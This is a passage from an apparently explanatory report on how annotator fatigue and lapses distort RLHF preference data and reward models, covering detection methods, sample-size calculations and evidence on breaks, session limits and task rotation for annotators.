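Lapses in attention distort the reward model most when the right answer is clearest. For example, if 99% of careful annotators would reject a response that contains dangerous medical advice, lapses lower the rejection rate in the data, and the reward model learns a much weaker penalty than it should.

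Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still approaches 77% rather than the true 80%. A developer who only needs to know which of two closely matched responses people prefer can compensate for lapses by collecting about 23% more labels. To recover the true gap, the developer would have to know how often annotators lapse and correct for it.

Ordinary quality control may miss lapses at this rate. Suppose a company adds ten checks, each with one obviously wrong response. An annotator who lapses 10% of the time still guesses right on half of those, so they pass each check 95% of the time and all ten about 60% of the time.

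Checking labels against an expert's is even less sensitive. If the annotator and the expert each choose the more popular response 80% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 68% of pairs. If the annotator lapses on 10% of comparisons, agreement falls to 66.2%. An auditor would have to check more than 5,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

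Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under more favourable assumptions. Even an expert who knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response would need to check 100 to 500 labels to spot a careless annotator in three of their four datasets. Checking that many is impractical if each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week. In the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer were enough.

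Still, fatigue would add to errors that are already common. Liu and colleagues cite estimates of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. If annotators lapse on 2% of comparisons early in a session and 5% later, clearer instructions might improve the labels more than preventing that increase would.

### Shifts that annotators share

Averaging works much less well when annotators err in the same direction. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. If annotators pick at random on 10% of comparisons, the longer response still wins half the time. If they choose the longer one on that 10%, it wins 55% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of the longer one. This can happen even if the annotators work for different companies and don't influence each other, as long as they fall back on the same rule.

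Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could produce a shared shift of this kind, with annotators coming to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional reassurance. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses preference labels.) The stress might come from upsetting prompts in the preference work itself or from other jobs, such as safety labelling.

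They describe the effect with two quantities. If a fraction f of labels come from annotators in the altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, then

recorded preference = p₀ + fδ

change in fitted gap = ln[(p₀ + fδ)/(1 − p₀ − fδ)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

where p₀ is the preference without the shift. For example, a shift of eight points in a quarter of labels moves an even 50% preference to 52% and creates a gap of 0.08.

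With 100 labels on comparable pairs, the standard error is five points, so this shift to 52% would be indistinguishable from noise. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, so the shift would be clearly detectable. The developer would then be more confident that people really prefer the reassuring response.

Training can then amplify a small gap in reward. Developers usually penalise an AI system for moving too far from its starting point, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the strength of this penalty λ. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ). A change of 0.08 raises the odds by about 8% if λ is 1, but more than doubles them if λ is 0.1. In practice, the effect also depends on how consistently the reward model favours that kind of response.

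Working conditions could also make annotators' judgments more alike. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. Their labels then carry only as much information as those of 48 independent people. Such correlation makes any estimate of the average shift less certain, but does not enlarge the shift itself. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators, so the 48 is illustrative, as are the values for f and δ.

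The hypothesis is also untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on evidence of distress among content moderators and safety labellers, and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The direction of the shift is uncertain too, because an exhausted annotator might become impatient with long emotional replies and prefer short, practical ones, which would push the reward model the other way.

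The planned pilot would measure AI responses rather than annotators. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three versions of the openly available model Tulu 3 8B, taken from successive stages of training. The pilot would test whether emotional reassurance can be measured reliably and whether it is concentrated in answers to distressing prompts. Even a positive result could not show that tired or distressed people were the cause, because an AI system, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tulu's training. A company might also have chosen to make its model more reassuring.

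A direct test would follow individual annotators and check whether their preferences drift within sessions or as their exposure to upsetting material grows. It would have to account for changes in topic, rubric and the AI system being rated. If no drift remained, the hypothesis would be much weaker. The necessary records are mostly private, and public preference datasets seldom include time on task or breaks. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators cannot replace this test, because those labels would contain the same drift.

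## How to detect decline in annotation records

A company that employs annotators can use its records to test for within-session decline, which is a fall in label quality from the start to the end of one session for the same rater and comparable items. Outsiders rarely can. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include time stamps, but that rater IDs are unreliable and details of how the work was assigned are often missing. Without a rater ID, an analyst can't tell whether the late labels came from tired raters or different ones.

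### What to record

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Rater | Allows comparison of each person with themselves |
| Local time of each label | Shows time-of-day effects, which UTC alone can hide |
| Shift start | Separates hours at work from time since the last break |
| Start and end of each break | Shows when time on task returns to zero |
| Position in session | Measures how many items the rater has judged since the last substantial break |
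| Item, including the side each response was on | Allows comparison of the same item early and late |
| Label | Provides the outcome, including ties |

If the records don't show breaks, researchers must infer them from gaps between time stamps. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, started a new session after any gap of more than 60 minutes between a user's comments. Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, studied answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, and chose a cutoff of 100 minutes based on the lengths of the gaps. Most gaps were either 10 to 20 minutes or more than a day, so any cutoff in between gave much the same sessions.

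Gaps in labelling work are shorter and harder to interpret. An annotator who submits nothing for 15 minutes may be resting, reading a long response or waiting for the next task. A direct record of breaks avoids this guesswork.

### Why the order must be random

Raters' agreement with a reference label can fall during a session without fatigue if the software sends more of the easy items first. Suppose raters agree with the label on 85% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, however long they have worked. If easy items make up 80% of the first half of the session and 20% of the second, agreement drops from 82% to 73%.

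Giving each rater the items in a different random order removes this problem. But raters can undo the randomisation by skipping items or saving long ones until after a break, as the judges may have done in the Israeli parole hearings. The software should therefore either prevent skipping or record every item it offers.

### When tired raters leave early

Even with random order, the average quality of late labels can mislead, because some raters have already stopped. In this example, 60 sessions last two hours and 40 last four, with the same number of labels every hour.

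| Hour | Agreement in short sessions | Agreement in long sessions | Average of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 2nd | 76% | 88% | 81% |
| 3rd | – | 86% | 86% |
| 4th | – | 84% | 84% |

Agreement falls every hour in both groups, but the overall average is 84% in the first hour and in the last, because the less accurate raters leave before the last hour.

*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) shows that pooling sessions of different lengths can hide a decline within them. When all Stack Exchange sessions were pooled, later answers were more likely to be accepted by the person who had asked the question. Within sessions of the same length, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. The pooled data showed the opposite trend because the later answers came from users who wrote several in one sitting, and those users wrote better answers. Similarly,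 Facebook users seemed to spend longer on each post as a session went on, but within sessions of equal length they sped up.

Lerman recommends shuffling the data to check whether a trend comes from the mix of users. Randomly reordering the answers within each session removes any real effect of position. The rise in the pooled Stack Exchange data remained after a similar shuffle of the time gaps between answers, which shows that it came from the mix of users.

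But comparing sessions of equal length can show a false decline. Suppose raters never tire but log off after a pair that confuses them. Confusing pairs will then be more common at the end of sessions, and the last labels will look worse. The shuffle test cannot detect this, because shuffling also moves the confusing pairs away from the end. A company can avoid the problem by fixing session lengths in advance for a trial period and paying raters for the full time, so that when they stop does not depend on how the work is going.

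### A simple model

Singer and colleagues predicted the quality of a Reddit comment from its position in the session, the length of the session and a separate starting level for each user. Each further comment in a session was about 2% shorter and drew about 6% fewer replies. These are weak measures of quality, but the same method works for labels. A basic version for annotation is

agreement = a + b × position + c × experience + d

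Here agreement is the percentage chance that a label matches a reference label, such as one from a rested panel. Position is the number of items since the last substantial break, and experience is the number of items the rater has judged on the project so far, both in hundreds.

- **a** is the rater's own starting level, with a separate value for each rater. It keeps a careful rater who works long sessions from making late labels look good.
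- **b** is the change in agreement for every 100 items since the break, for the same rater at the same hour and level of experience. A value of −2 means that agreement falls by two points per 100 items, which is the within-session decline.
- **c** is the change for every 100 items of total experience. It is positive if raters are still learning and negative if they lose interest over the weeks.
- **d** is the difference between the local hour and a reference hour, such as 10 a.m. It needs a separate value for each part of the day, because the effect of the hour does not follow a straight line.

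Experience and position in a session can have opposite effects on quality. In Ferrara and colleagues' data, the share of answers accepted fell from about 36% for the first answer to under 33.5% for the last in sessions of four answers. But it rose from about 25% for the tenth of answers written with the least experience to 40% for the tenth written with the most. Part of that rise may have come from poor performers leaving the site. A model can account for this by giving each person a separate starting level.

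The model can estimate b and d separately only if raters start work or take breaks at different times, so that position and local hour do not always rise together.

Position and experience have a similar problem. Within a session, experience equals the experience the rater started with, E, plus position, so the model becomes

agreement = (a + c × E) + (b + c) × position + d

If each rater works only one session, position in the session and experience increase together, so an analyst can estimate only the sum of their effects, b + c, and gains from practice can hide fatigue. With several sessions per rater, the analyst can separate the two effects, because position returns to zero after a break while experience carries over.

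A rater may also work longer on days when the work is going well. Singer and colleagues accounted for this by including session length. Giving every session its own starting level would be more thorough, but it would leave only comparisons within sessions, so b and c again could not be estimated separately. This matters less for experienced raters who have stopped improving, because their c is close to zero.

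Annotators also gain experience over time, so the effect of a new rubric or a new version of the AI system can be mistaken for learning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels around the time the rubric or system changed.

The model assumes a steady decline at the same rate for everyone. In vigilance experiments, much of the decline came in the first half-hour, so it is safer to estimate a separate level for each block of items, such as 1 to 25 and 26 to 50. Singer and colleagues also suggest letting the rate of decline vary by person.

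### Measuring quality without a right answer

Preference labels usually have no answer key, so b can only be as informative as the outcome that stands in for accuracy.

Measuring **self-agreement** requires showing raters some items twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 people labelled 200 short texts in four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so the rate would probably be higher for ordinary items. The paper also describes two studies in which consistency fell as the interval between the two judgments grew. If the interval is very short, though, raters may answer from memory.

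A company can test for decline by having raters label the same item twice, always two weeks apart. The first label comes early in a session, and the second comes at a random position in a later session. If raters match their first label less often when the repeat comes late in the session, their consistency declines with time on task. Ordinary inconsistency and learning affect early and late repeats equally, so they do not distort the comparison.

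The repeat should also swap the positions of the two responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, because an annotator who always picks the left-hand response would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The same study included pairs of identical responses, for which "about the same" is the right answer even in a subjective task. But an annotator who has begun to choose "about the same" for everything would pass that check every time.

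High self-agreement does not prove that labels are good. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found that an expert reader who labelled three Sumerian myths twice, months apart, divided the texts in much the same places but named the parts differently. She suggests that unusually stable labels presented as human may have come from an AI model. Her study covers only one reader, but some annotators do use AI systems to choose for them, which could raise their self-agreement. Repeats also add work, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can encourage carelessness and lower standards in tired raters.

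**Agreement with a rested panel** compares each label with those of several people who judged the same item early in their own sessions, so no one has to see an item twice. Raters may disagree with the panel for good reasons, which is why *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that self-consistency is especially useful for subjective tasks. But stable differences of taste lower agreement equally at the start and end of a session, so they do not create a false decline. The panel has to be rested because tired members might fall back on the same easy rule as the raters they are checking.

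**The share of ties or repeated labels** can be calculated without collecting extra data, and Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend monitoring runs of identical labels. But these shares depend heavily on the items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers written with and without personal information about them. Under one set of instructions, they called 21.1% of pairs from GPT-5.2 "about the same", compared with 9.8% of pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a session moved from Gemini pairs to GPT-5.2 pairs, the share of ties could double even if no one was getting tired.

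The table shows how each measure would change if raters behaved differently late in a session. Self-agreement here means agreement with the judgment the same rater made earlier, when rested.

| Late change | Self-agreement | Agreement with rested panel | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | Falls | Falls | Moves towards an even split |
| Always picks the left-hand response | Falls | Falls | More choices on the left |
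| Always picks the longer response | Falls if the rater had a steady preference | No change on evenly split pairs | More choices of the longer response |
| Picks "about the same" more often | Usually falls | Usually falls | More ties |
| None, but a bias from the first item | No change | No change | No change |

A shift towards choosing the longer response is easy to miss. Suppose rested raters split evenly between the longer and shorter response on each pair. If tired raters always choose the longer one, they still agree with a rested panel member 50% of the time. Their agreement with one another rises from 50% to 100%, which a manager might mistake for an improvement. The change is visible in the share of choices that favour the longer response, but only if someone measures length. A company should therefore choose a few features like length to measure in advance.

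Comparing early and late labels cannot reveal a bias that all raters share from the start. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as items with known answers or labels from judges recruited and trained separately.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose raters agree with a rested panel on 80% of items early in a session, and a company wants to know whether this falls to 76% later. If the panel's choice is always A or B, random picks match it half the time, so lapses on about 13% of comparisons would produce this fall. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the number of judgments needed in each period is

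(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

This assumes that every judgment is independent. Judgments by one rater resemble each other, because some people agree with the panel more than others do, so they contain less information than the same number from different people. The design effect, the same formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of raters, gives the necessary increase:

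1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of judgments per rater in each period and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 3,280 judgments per period.

| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Judgments per period | Raters per period |
|---|---|---|---|
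| 5 | 1.20 | 2,016 | 404 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,276 | 164 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,996 | 100 |

Collecting more judgments from the same people soon stops helping. With this correlation, a company would need at least 84 raters per period, no matter how many items each rater judged.

These figures apply if different people work in the early and late periods. Comparing each rater's early and late work can reduce them considerably, because a rater who often disagrees with the panel does so in both periods, and that tendency cancels out. If ρ is 0.05 both within and between periods, the factor drops from 1.95 to 0.95, and about 1,600 judgments from 80 raters are enough in each period. If raters decline at different rates, their early and late results are less correlated. With a correlation of 0.04 between periods, the factor is 1.15, and the company needs about 97 raters.

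Measuring self-agreement takes more judgments. If one item in 20 is a repeat, raters have to judge about 32,000 items in each period to produce 1,600 repeats.

Small declines are much harder to detect. Lapses on about 3% of comparisons would cause a fall from 80% to 79%, and detecting that fall takes roughly 25,600 independent judgments per period.

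## Breaks, session limits and task rotation

A company that finds its annotators' performance declining within a session can give them breaks, limit the length of each session, or move them to a different task. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from work other than annotation, and few researchers have measured accuracy, output and wellbeing together. In the table, output means the amount of good work a person does in a fixed period that includes any breaks.

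| Remedy | Accuracy | Output | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Mixed: a gain on one very tiring task, no average gain after mental tasks | Probably lower over a single hour | Moderate evidence of less fatigue |
| Session limits | Moderate evidence for scoring speech, weak for screening baggage | Moderate evidence for scoring speech | Weak and conflicting |
| Task rotation | Almost no evidence | Weak evidence that depends on the tasks | Almost no evidence |

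### A ten-minute rest in an hour of online work

*Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest* (Schubert and Wang, 2025) describes the experiment closest to paid labelling. Schubert and Wang hired 832 low-income workers in South Africa for about an hour of online work. The workers saw each pair of flight paths for two seconds and clicked "safe" unless the planes were about to collide. Each segment took about ten minutes and contained 300 images, 20 of which showed planes on a collision course.

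After two segments, the workers said whether they would rather rest or work during the third. Schubert and Wang followed the wishes of a randomly chosen 5% and assigned everyone else at random, which left 790 people for the main analysis. Those who rested listened to a relaxation recording. Everyone then worked for two more segments.

Workers earned a bonus for a segment only if they missed no more than two of the 20 collision courses and classified more than 75% of all images correctly. The bonus was £1 for each of the first three segments and £3 for each of the last two.

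Rest raised earnings in the last two segments by 23%. Over the last three segments, workers who had rested for ten minutes earned as much from the task as those who had worked throughout. Counting the 50p they could earn for listening to the recording, they earned 9% more.

Rest was financially worthwhile only because the later segments paid three times as much, as Schubert and Wang acknowledge. The table gives estimates of how many segments people passed and what they would have earned at a flat rate, based on their average earnings.

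| | Worked throughout | Rested during the third segment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the third segment | 71% | – |
| Passed each later segment | 52% | 64% |
| Average number of segments passed | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| Average bonuses at the actual rates | £3.83 | £3.83 |
| Average bonuses at £1 a segment | £1.75 | £1.27 |

At a flat rate, the workers who rested would have earned 27% less from the task, assuming the lower pay did not change how hard anyone tried. The experiment does not show that a break would leave most annotators' earnings unchanged, because their pay does not triple towards the end of an hour.

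The researchers decided on the rising pay before they had any results. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists record plans for trials, did not include it in April, but they added it on 19 June, the day before the trial began.

The effect on accuracy was probably much smaller than 23%, because the bonus was all or nothing. If all the workers were equally good at the task, cutting missed collision courses from about 13% to 11% would raise the pass rate from 52% to 64%. Real workers differ, so these miss rates are only an illustration.

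The task was also unusually tiring. Schubert and Wang chose it because performance on it declines quickly. People must click on nearly every image, so they click out of habit and have to stop themselves when a collision course appears. Participants who worked throughout missed an average of 2.0 collision courses in the first segment and 3.7 in the last. An annotator who can take a minute over each comparison may benefit less from rest.

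The experiment also does not isolate the effect of resting. By the fourth segment, the rested group had done ten minutes less of the task than the others, so part of their advantage may have come from doing less work. By chance, they had also done worse before the break, when 63% of them passed the first segment compared with 72% of the others. Schubert and Wang adjusted for this difference, and the 23% figure depends on that adjustment.

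The results for wellbeing were modest. Workers who rested were about six percentage points less likely to say they felt tired at the end, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. They were no happier and no more satisfied with the task.

### Why few workers chose to rest

Only 19% of the workers wanted the break, even though it came with a small payment. Workers could also pause between segments, but the median worker spent 16 seconds or less on each page that allowed it. Among those who turned down the break, 65% said they wanted to earn as much as possible, 46% wanted control over their own schedule and 24% worried about seeming lazy.

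Workers who had not rested predicted that a break would lower earnings by about 5%, but it raised them by 9%. Schubert and Wang conclude that people underestimate the value of rest. But if every segment had paid £1, resting would have lowered total earnings by about 9%, even with the payment for the recording. The workers may have relied on their experience of ordinary piecework, where their prediction would have been roughly right.

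The low uptake matters to an annotation company whether or not the workers were mistaken. If breaks are optional and unpaid, most people may skip them, and those who take them will probably differ from those who don't. In this experiment, people who felt more tired or had performed worse were more likely to want the break, so a company that simply compared the two groups' labels could conclude that breaks do harm.

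### Other evidence on short breaks

On average across many experiments, short breaks make people feel better but do not clearly improve their work. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples totalling 2,335 people, with breaks of eight seconds to ten minutes. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour breaks.

| Outcome | Samples | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
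|---|---|---|
| More energy | 9 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.55) |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.50) |
| Performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| Performance after mental tasks | 9 | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.20) |
| Performance after creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| Performance after clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 (0.01 to 1.12) |

With an effect of 0.35, someone who took a break would feel less tired than someone from the comparison group about 60% of the time. People rated their own energy and fatigue, and they knew whether they had taken a break, so expectations could explain some of the difference. Albulescu and colleagues judged only four of the 22 samples to have a low risk of bias.

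The result for mental tasks, the most relevant to annotation, is close to zero. But in 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had a break or free time, which would make any benefit harder to see.

Longer breaks were better for performance. Each extra minute was associated with an effect about 0.07 standard deviations larger, so a ten-minute break would help by about half a standard deviation more than a three-minute one. This could explain why Schubert and Wang found a benefit from ten minutes' rest. It also fits the resource depletion theory of vigilance, which predicts that very short breaks restore little. However, the three shortest breaks, of eight to ten seconds, all interrupted memory tests, so the trend may partly reflect the type of task.

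In *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016) analysed about two million computer-based tests that Danish schoolchildren took over four school years. Test times depended on the class timetable and on when the school's computers were free, so stronger pupils were unlikely to have been systematically tested earlier in the day.

Pupils' scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. That rise would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 51st percentile. The weakest pupils gained 2.7%, while the strongest did not benefit.

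These gains come from comparing test hours that usually follow a break with those that do not. The researchers surveyed schools about when breaks took place, but did not record what each pupil did. Children eat, play and talk during breaks, so the result cannot show which of these helped. The comparison is good evidence that the average benefit was real but tiny, at least for children taking a test that mattered little to them.

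After questions arose about the data in some of Gino's other papers, her collaborators began using the website Many Co-Authors to record her role in their joint work. Sievertsen writes there that Gino never had access to the raw data and took no part in the analysis.

Some studies of people at work measured only how they felt. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised trial in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation were less tired afterwards than those who took none. Driving examiners who rested between tests reported less distress and more energy at the end of an eight-hour day. Both results support breaks for wellbeing, whatever their effect on accuracy.

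### Breaks in crowd work

On Mechanical Turk, short diversions affected how long people kept working more than how accurately they worked. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, hired 270 workers for three kinds of task. A third worked without breaks, a third occasionally saw a comic and a third played a game in which they could gamble some of their earnings. The table shows how much work people did before leaving, relative to those who had no breaks, calculated from the published estimates.

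| Task | With the game | With the comic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times* | 4.6 times* |
| Deciding whether two database entries match | 1.3 times | 2.8 times* |
| Identifying images quickly | 0.5 times* | 1.5 times |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 30 workers in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a useful improvement.

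Keeping people longer is not always good for the data. A bored worker who stays another hour because of a comic will produce more labels, but those labels may be poor. Several of the same researchers returned to the idea of such breaks in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), which calls them "micro-diversions".

### Legal limits for screeners and controllers

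Airport security officers in the EU may examine X-ray images of cabin baggage for only 20 minutes at a time before spending 10 minutes away from the images, according to CASRA (2023), a security research group. The rules for hold baggage and cargo say staff should "normally" keep to these times, and they apply only while images arrive without interruption. A screener who often waits for the next suitcase could therefore stay at the screen longer.

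EU Regulation 2017/373 requires each air traffic control provider to decide how long its controllers may direct traffic without a break and to build that limit into the roster. Limits can therefore differ between a quiet regional tower and a busy control centre, but their quality depends on each provider's evidence.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, writes that the 20-minute limit for screeners is probably based on laboratory studies of vigilance, a view she attributes to an airport security expert. Those studies could plausibly have suggested 20 minutes, since much of the decline happens by then. But the limit does not seem to come from research on baggage screening, where people look for many kinds of threat in cluttered bags, a very different task from Mackworth's clock test.

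Buser and her colleagues tested longer periods in a laboratory experiment, in which screeners examined images for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it. Their criterion for calling a bag dangerous did change over the hour. The results also suggested that working without breaks might be more distressing.

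In the four-month field test at a European airport, screeners in a remote room worked for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their hit rate fell with time only when they had to examine many images per minute. As the session went on, they also became faster and rejected fewer bags, much as mammogram readers became faster and recalled fewer women. Screeners who worked longer sessions did not report more distress.

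Airports can easily measure hit rates because their screening software inserts pictures of fake threats into about 1% to 4% of real images. But Buser found that measuring one screener's hit rate with acceptable reliability takes about 100 of these pictures, so the screener would have to examine between 2,500 and 10,000 images. An annotation company that inserts faulty responses to check for missed errors would face the same problem.

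Buser suggests that airports consider periods of 30 to 40 minutes. CASRA, whose chairman Adrian Schwaninger worked on these studies, adds the condition that officers can stop early when their concentration fades. This condition limits what the field test can show, because screeners differed widely in how long they worked, and the results from late in the hour may come mainly from people who could cope with working that long. Performance could be worse if 40 minutes were compulsory.

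For judging work, a two-hour limit has better support than a 20-minute one, except perhaps when the software sets a fast pace. Examiners who scored spoken English did best with two-hour sessions, though mammogram readers in England showed no clear loss of d′ over a similar period.

### When a change of task helps

European screeners can spend their ten minutes either resting or working at another post, such as helping passengers unpack, watching the metal detector or searching bags by hand. Under the rule, a change of task therefore counts as a break. Buser's laboratory experiment compared breaks with continuous work, so it does not test whether moving to another post works as well as a break.

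Albulescu and colleagues describe a theory that people recover when they stop facing the demands that tired them. On this view, an annotator who moves from comparing legal answers to comparing medical ones would gain little, because both involve close reading and weighing two texts. Recording speech or discussing a disputed guideline with colleagues would help more.

However, the crowd-work results of Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that breaks work better when they resemble the task. They suspect that the game did little for people matching database entries because it required a different kind of thinking, which made returning to work harder. The game was most disruptive for fast image labelling, where each item took so little effort that almost any interruption was a distraction.

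After a change of task, people tend to work more slowly and make more mistakes while they recall the new rules and get back into a rhythm. These effects are called switching costs. Suppose an annotator works at half speed for the first three minutes after every change, and so loses a minute and a half each time. Those losses would take up 15% of the working time if the annotator changed tasks every ten minutes, but only 2.5% with one change an hour. Infrequent changes can therefore be worthwhile even if each one gives only a small benefit.

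Task rotation is most likely to help when boredom is the problem, the new task makes different demands and people already know its rules. A more interesting task may briefly help an annotator who is sleepy at 5 a.m., but it will not replace the missing sleep. Frequent rotation is also a poor fit for long preference tasks, because annotators may have to reread a rubric at each switch and could apply one project's standards to another.

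For people who review disturbing material, the purpose of rotation is to reduce exposure. Spending half the day on harmless material halves the day's exposure, while a ten-minute break barely changes it. It is unknown whether this prevents harm over months, but the benefit would not depend on reviewers becoming more attentive.

### How much accuracy a break must buy

Whether a break pays for itself depends on how many labels a company loses and how much better the remaining ones are. One way to compare them is to calculate the information in the labels. If a label has two possible values and is correct with probability p, then

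information per label = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits. A label that is always correct contains one bit, and a random guess contains none.

Suppose an annotator who works without a break produces 480 labels an hour at 78% accuracy. A ten-minute break each hour would reduce output to 400 labels but raise accuracy to 80%.

| | Labels per hour | Accuracy | Bits per label | Total bits |
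|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 480 | 78% | 0.240 | 115 |
| Ten minutes' rest | 400 | 80% | 0.278 | 111 |

The totals are nearly equal, although the annotator who rests produces a sixth fewer labels. Rest would have to raise accuracy to 80.5% to match the 115 bits exactly. A five-minute break reduces output by only 40 labels, so it would have to raise accuracy to 79.2%.

The two-point gain from rest is assumed, not measured. If an attentive annotator is 80% accurate, lapses on one comparison in 15 would lower accuracy to 78%, so a break that prevented all those lapses would produce the assumed gain.

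The calculation also assumes that:

- each label has a correct answer, and both answers are equally likely beforehand;
- mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction;
- annotators work at the same speed with or without a break;
- the company has enough items to label and can make full use of noisy labels.

The assumption about independent mistakes probably matters most. A break that keeps tired annotators from falling back on a shared rule, such as choosing the longer response, is worth more than calculated. A rate of 480 labels an hour, or 7.5 seconds each, is also too fast for comparing long responses. At 45 seconds each, the label counts would be 80 and about 67, but the break-even accuracy would be the same.

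Accurate annotators have to gain much more from a ten-minute break for it to pay off.

| Accuracy without a break | Accuracy needed with a break | Share of errors the break must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.8% | 6% |
| 78% | 80.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 31% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 59% |

An hourly break is easier to justify on these grounds for difficult comparisons than for simple checks that people almost always get right. A rare mistake on a simple check can still cause serious harm, such as when an annotator approves dangerous medical advice, and the number of bits does not measure that harm.

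Who pays for breaks depends on how annotators are paid. A company that pays by the hour, including break time, gets 111 bits with breaks and 115 without them for the same money. When a company pays per label, breaks reduce its spending by a sixth and give it 16% more information from each label, but the annotator loses a sixth of their hourly income. Annotators paid per label therefore have a good reason to skip breaks, even when the company would benefit from them.

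### A schedule to trial

A reasonable schedule for preference annotators would be 50 minutes of labelling, a 10-minute break, another 50 minutes of labelling and then a 30-minute break. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this schedule than for others.

| Part of the schedule | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes' rest after 50 minutes | People feel less tired after short breaks, and ten minutes' rest improved performance on a very tiring task | The 50-minute interval, and the expectation that comparing responses will also benefit |
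| Breaks that start automatically and count as paid time | Only 19% of workers chose to rest | That people will use paid breaks to rest instead of doing other work |
| Half an hour off after just under two hours | Speech examiners did best with two-hour sessions | The length of the longer break |
| Freedom to stop early | Screeners differed widely in how long they worked | That guaranteed pay will make people willing to stop |
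| At most one change of task per session, during the break | An unrelated game drove away people doing fast image labelling | The number and timing of changes |

The company should begin without rotation, so that it can tell whether rest alone helps. The same annotators could work both this schedule and 110 minutes without a break, in random order, with the same half-hour off afterwards. Their pay should be the same under both schedules, and items should come in random order. The company should check a sample of labels, count the labels produced and ask annotators how tired they feel.

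The short break takes up 9% of the labelling time in each session. If accuracy is 78% without the break, it has to rise to about 79.3% with it for the session to yield as much information. Detecting a gain that small would take about 16,000 independent checked labels under each schedule, or fewer if the company compares each annotator's accuracy under both schedules. If the gain is smaller but annotators are clearly less tired, the company would have to decide whether to give up a few per cent of its output for their wellbeing.
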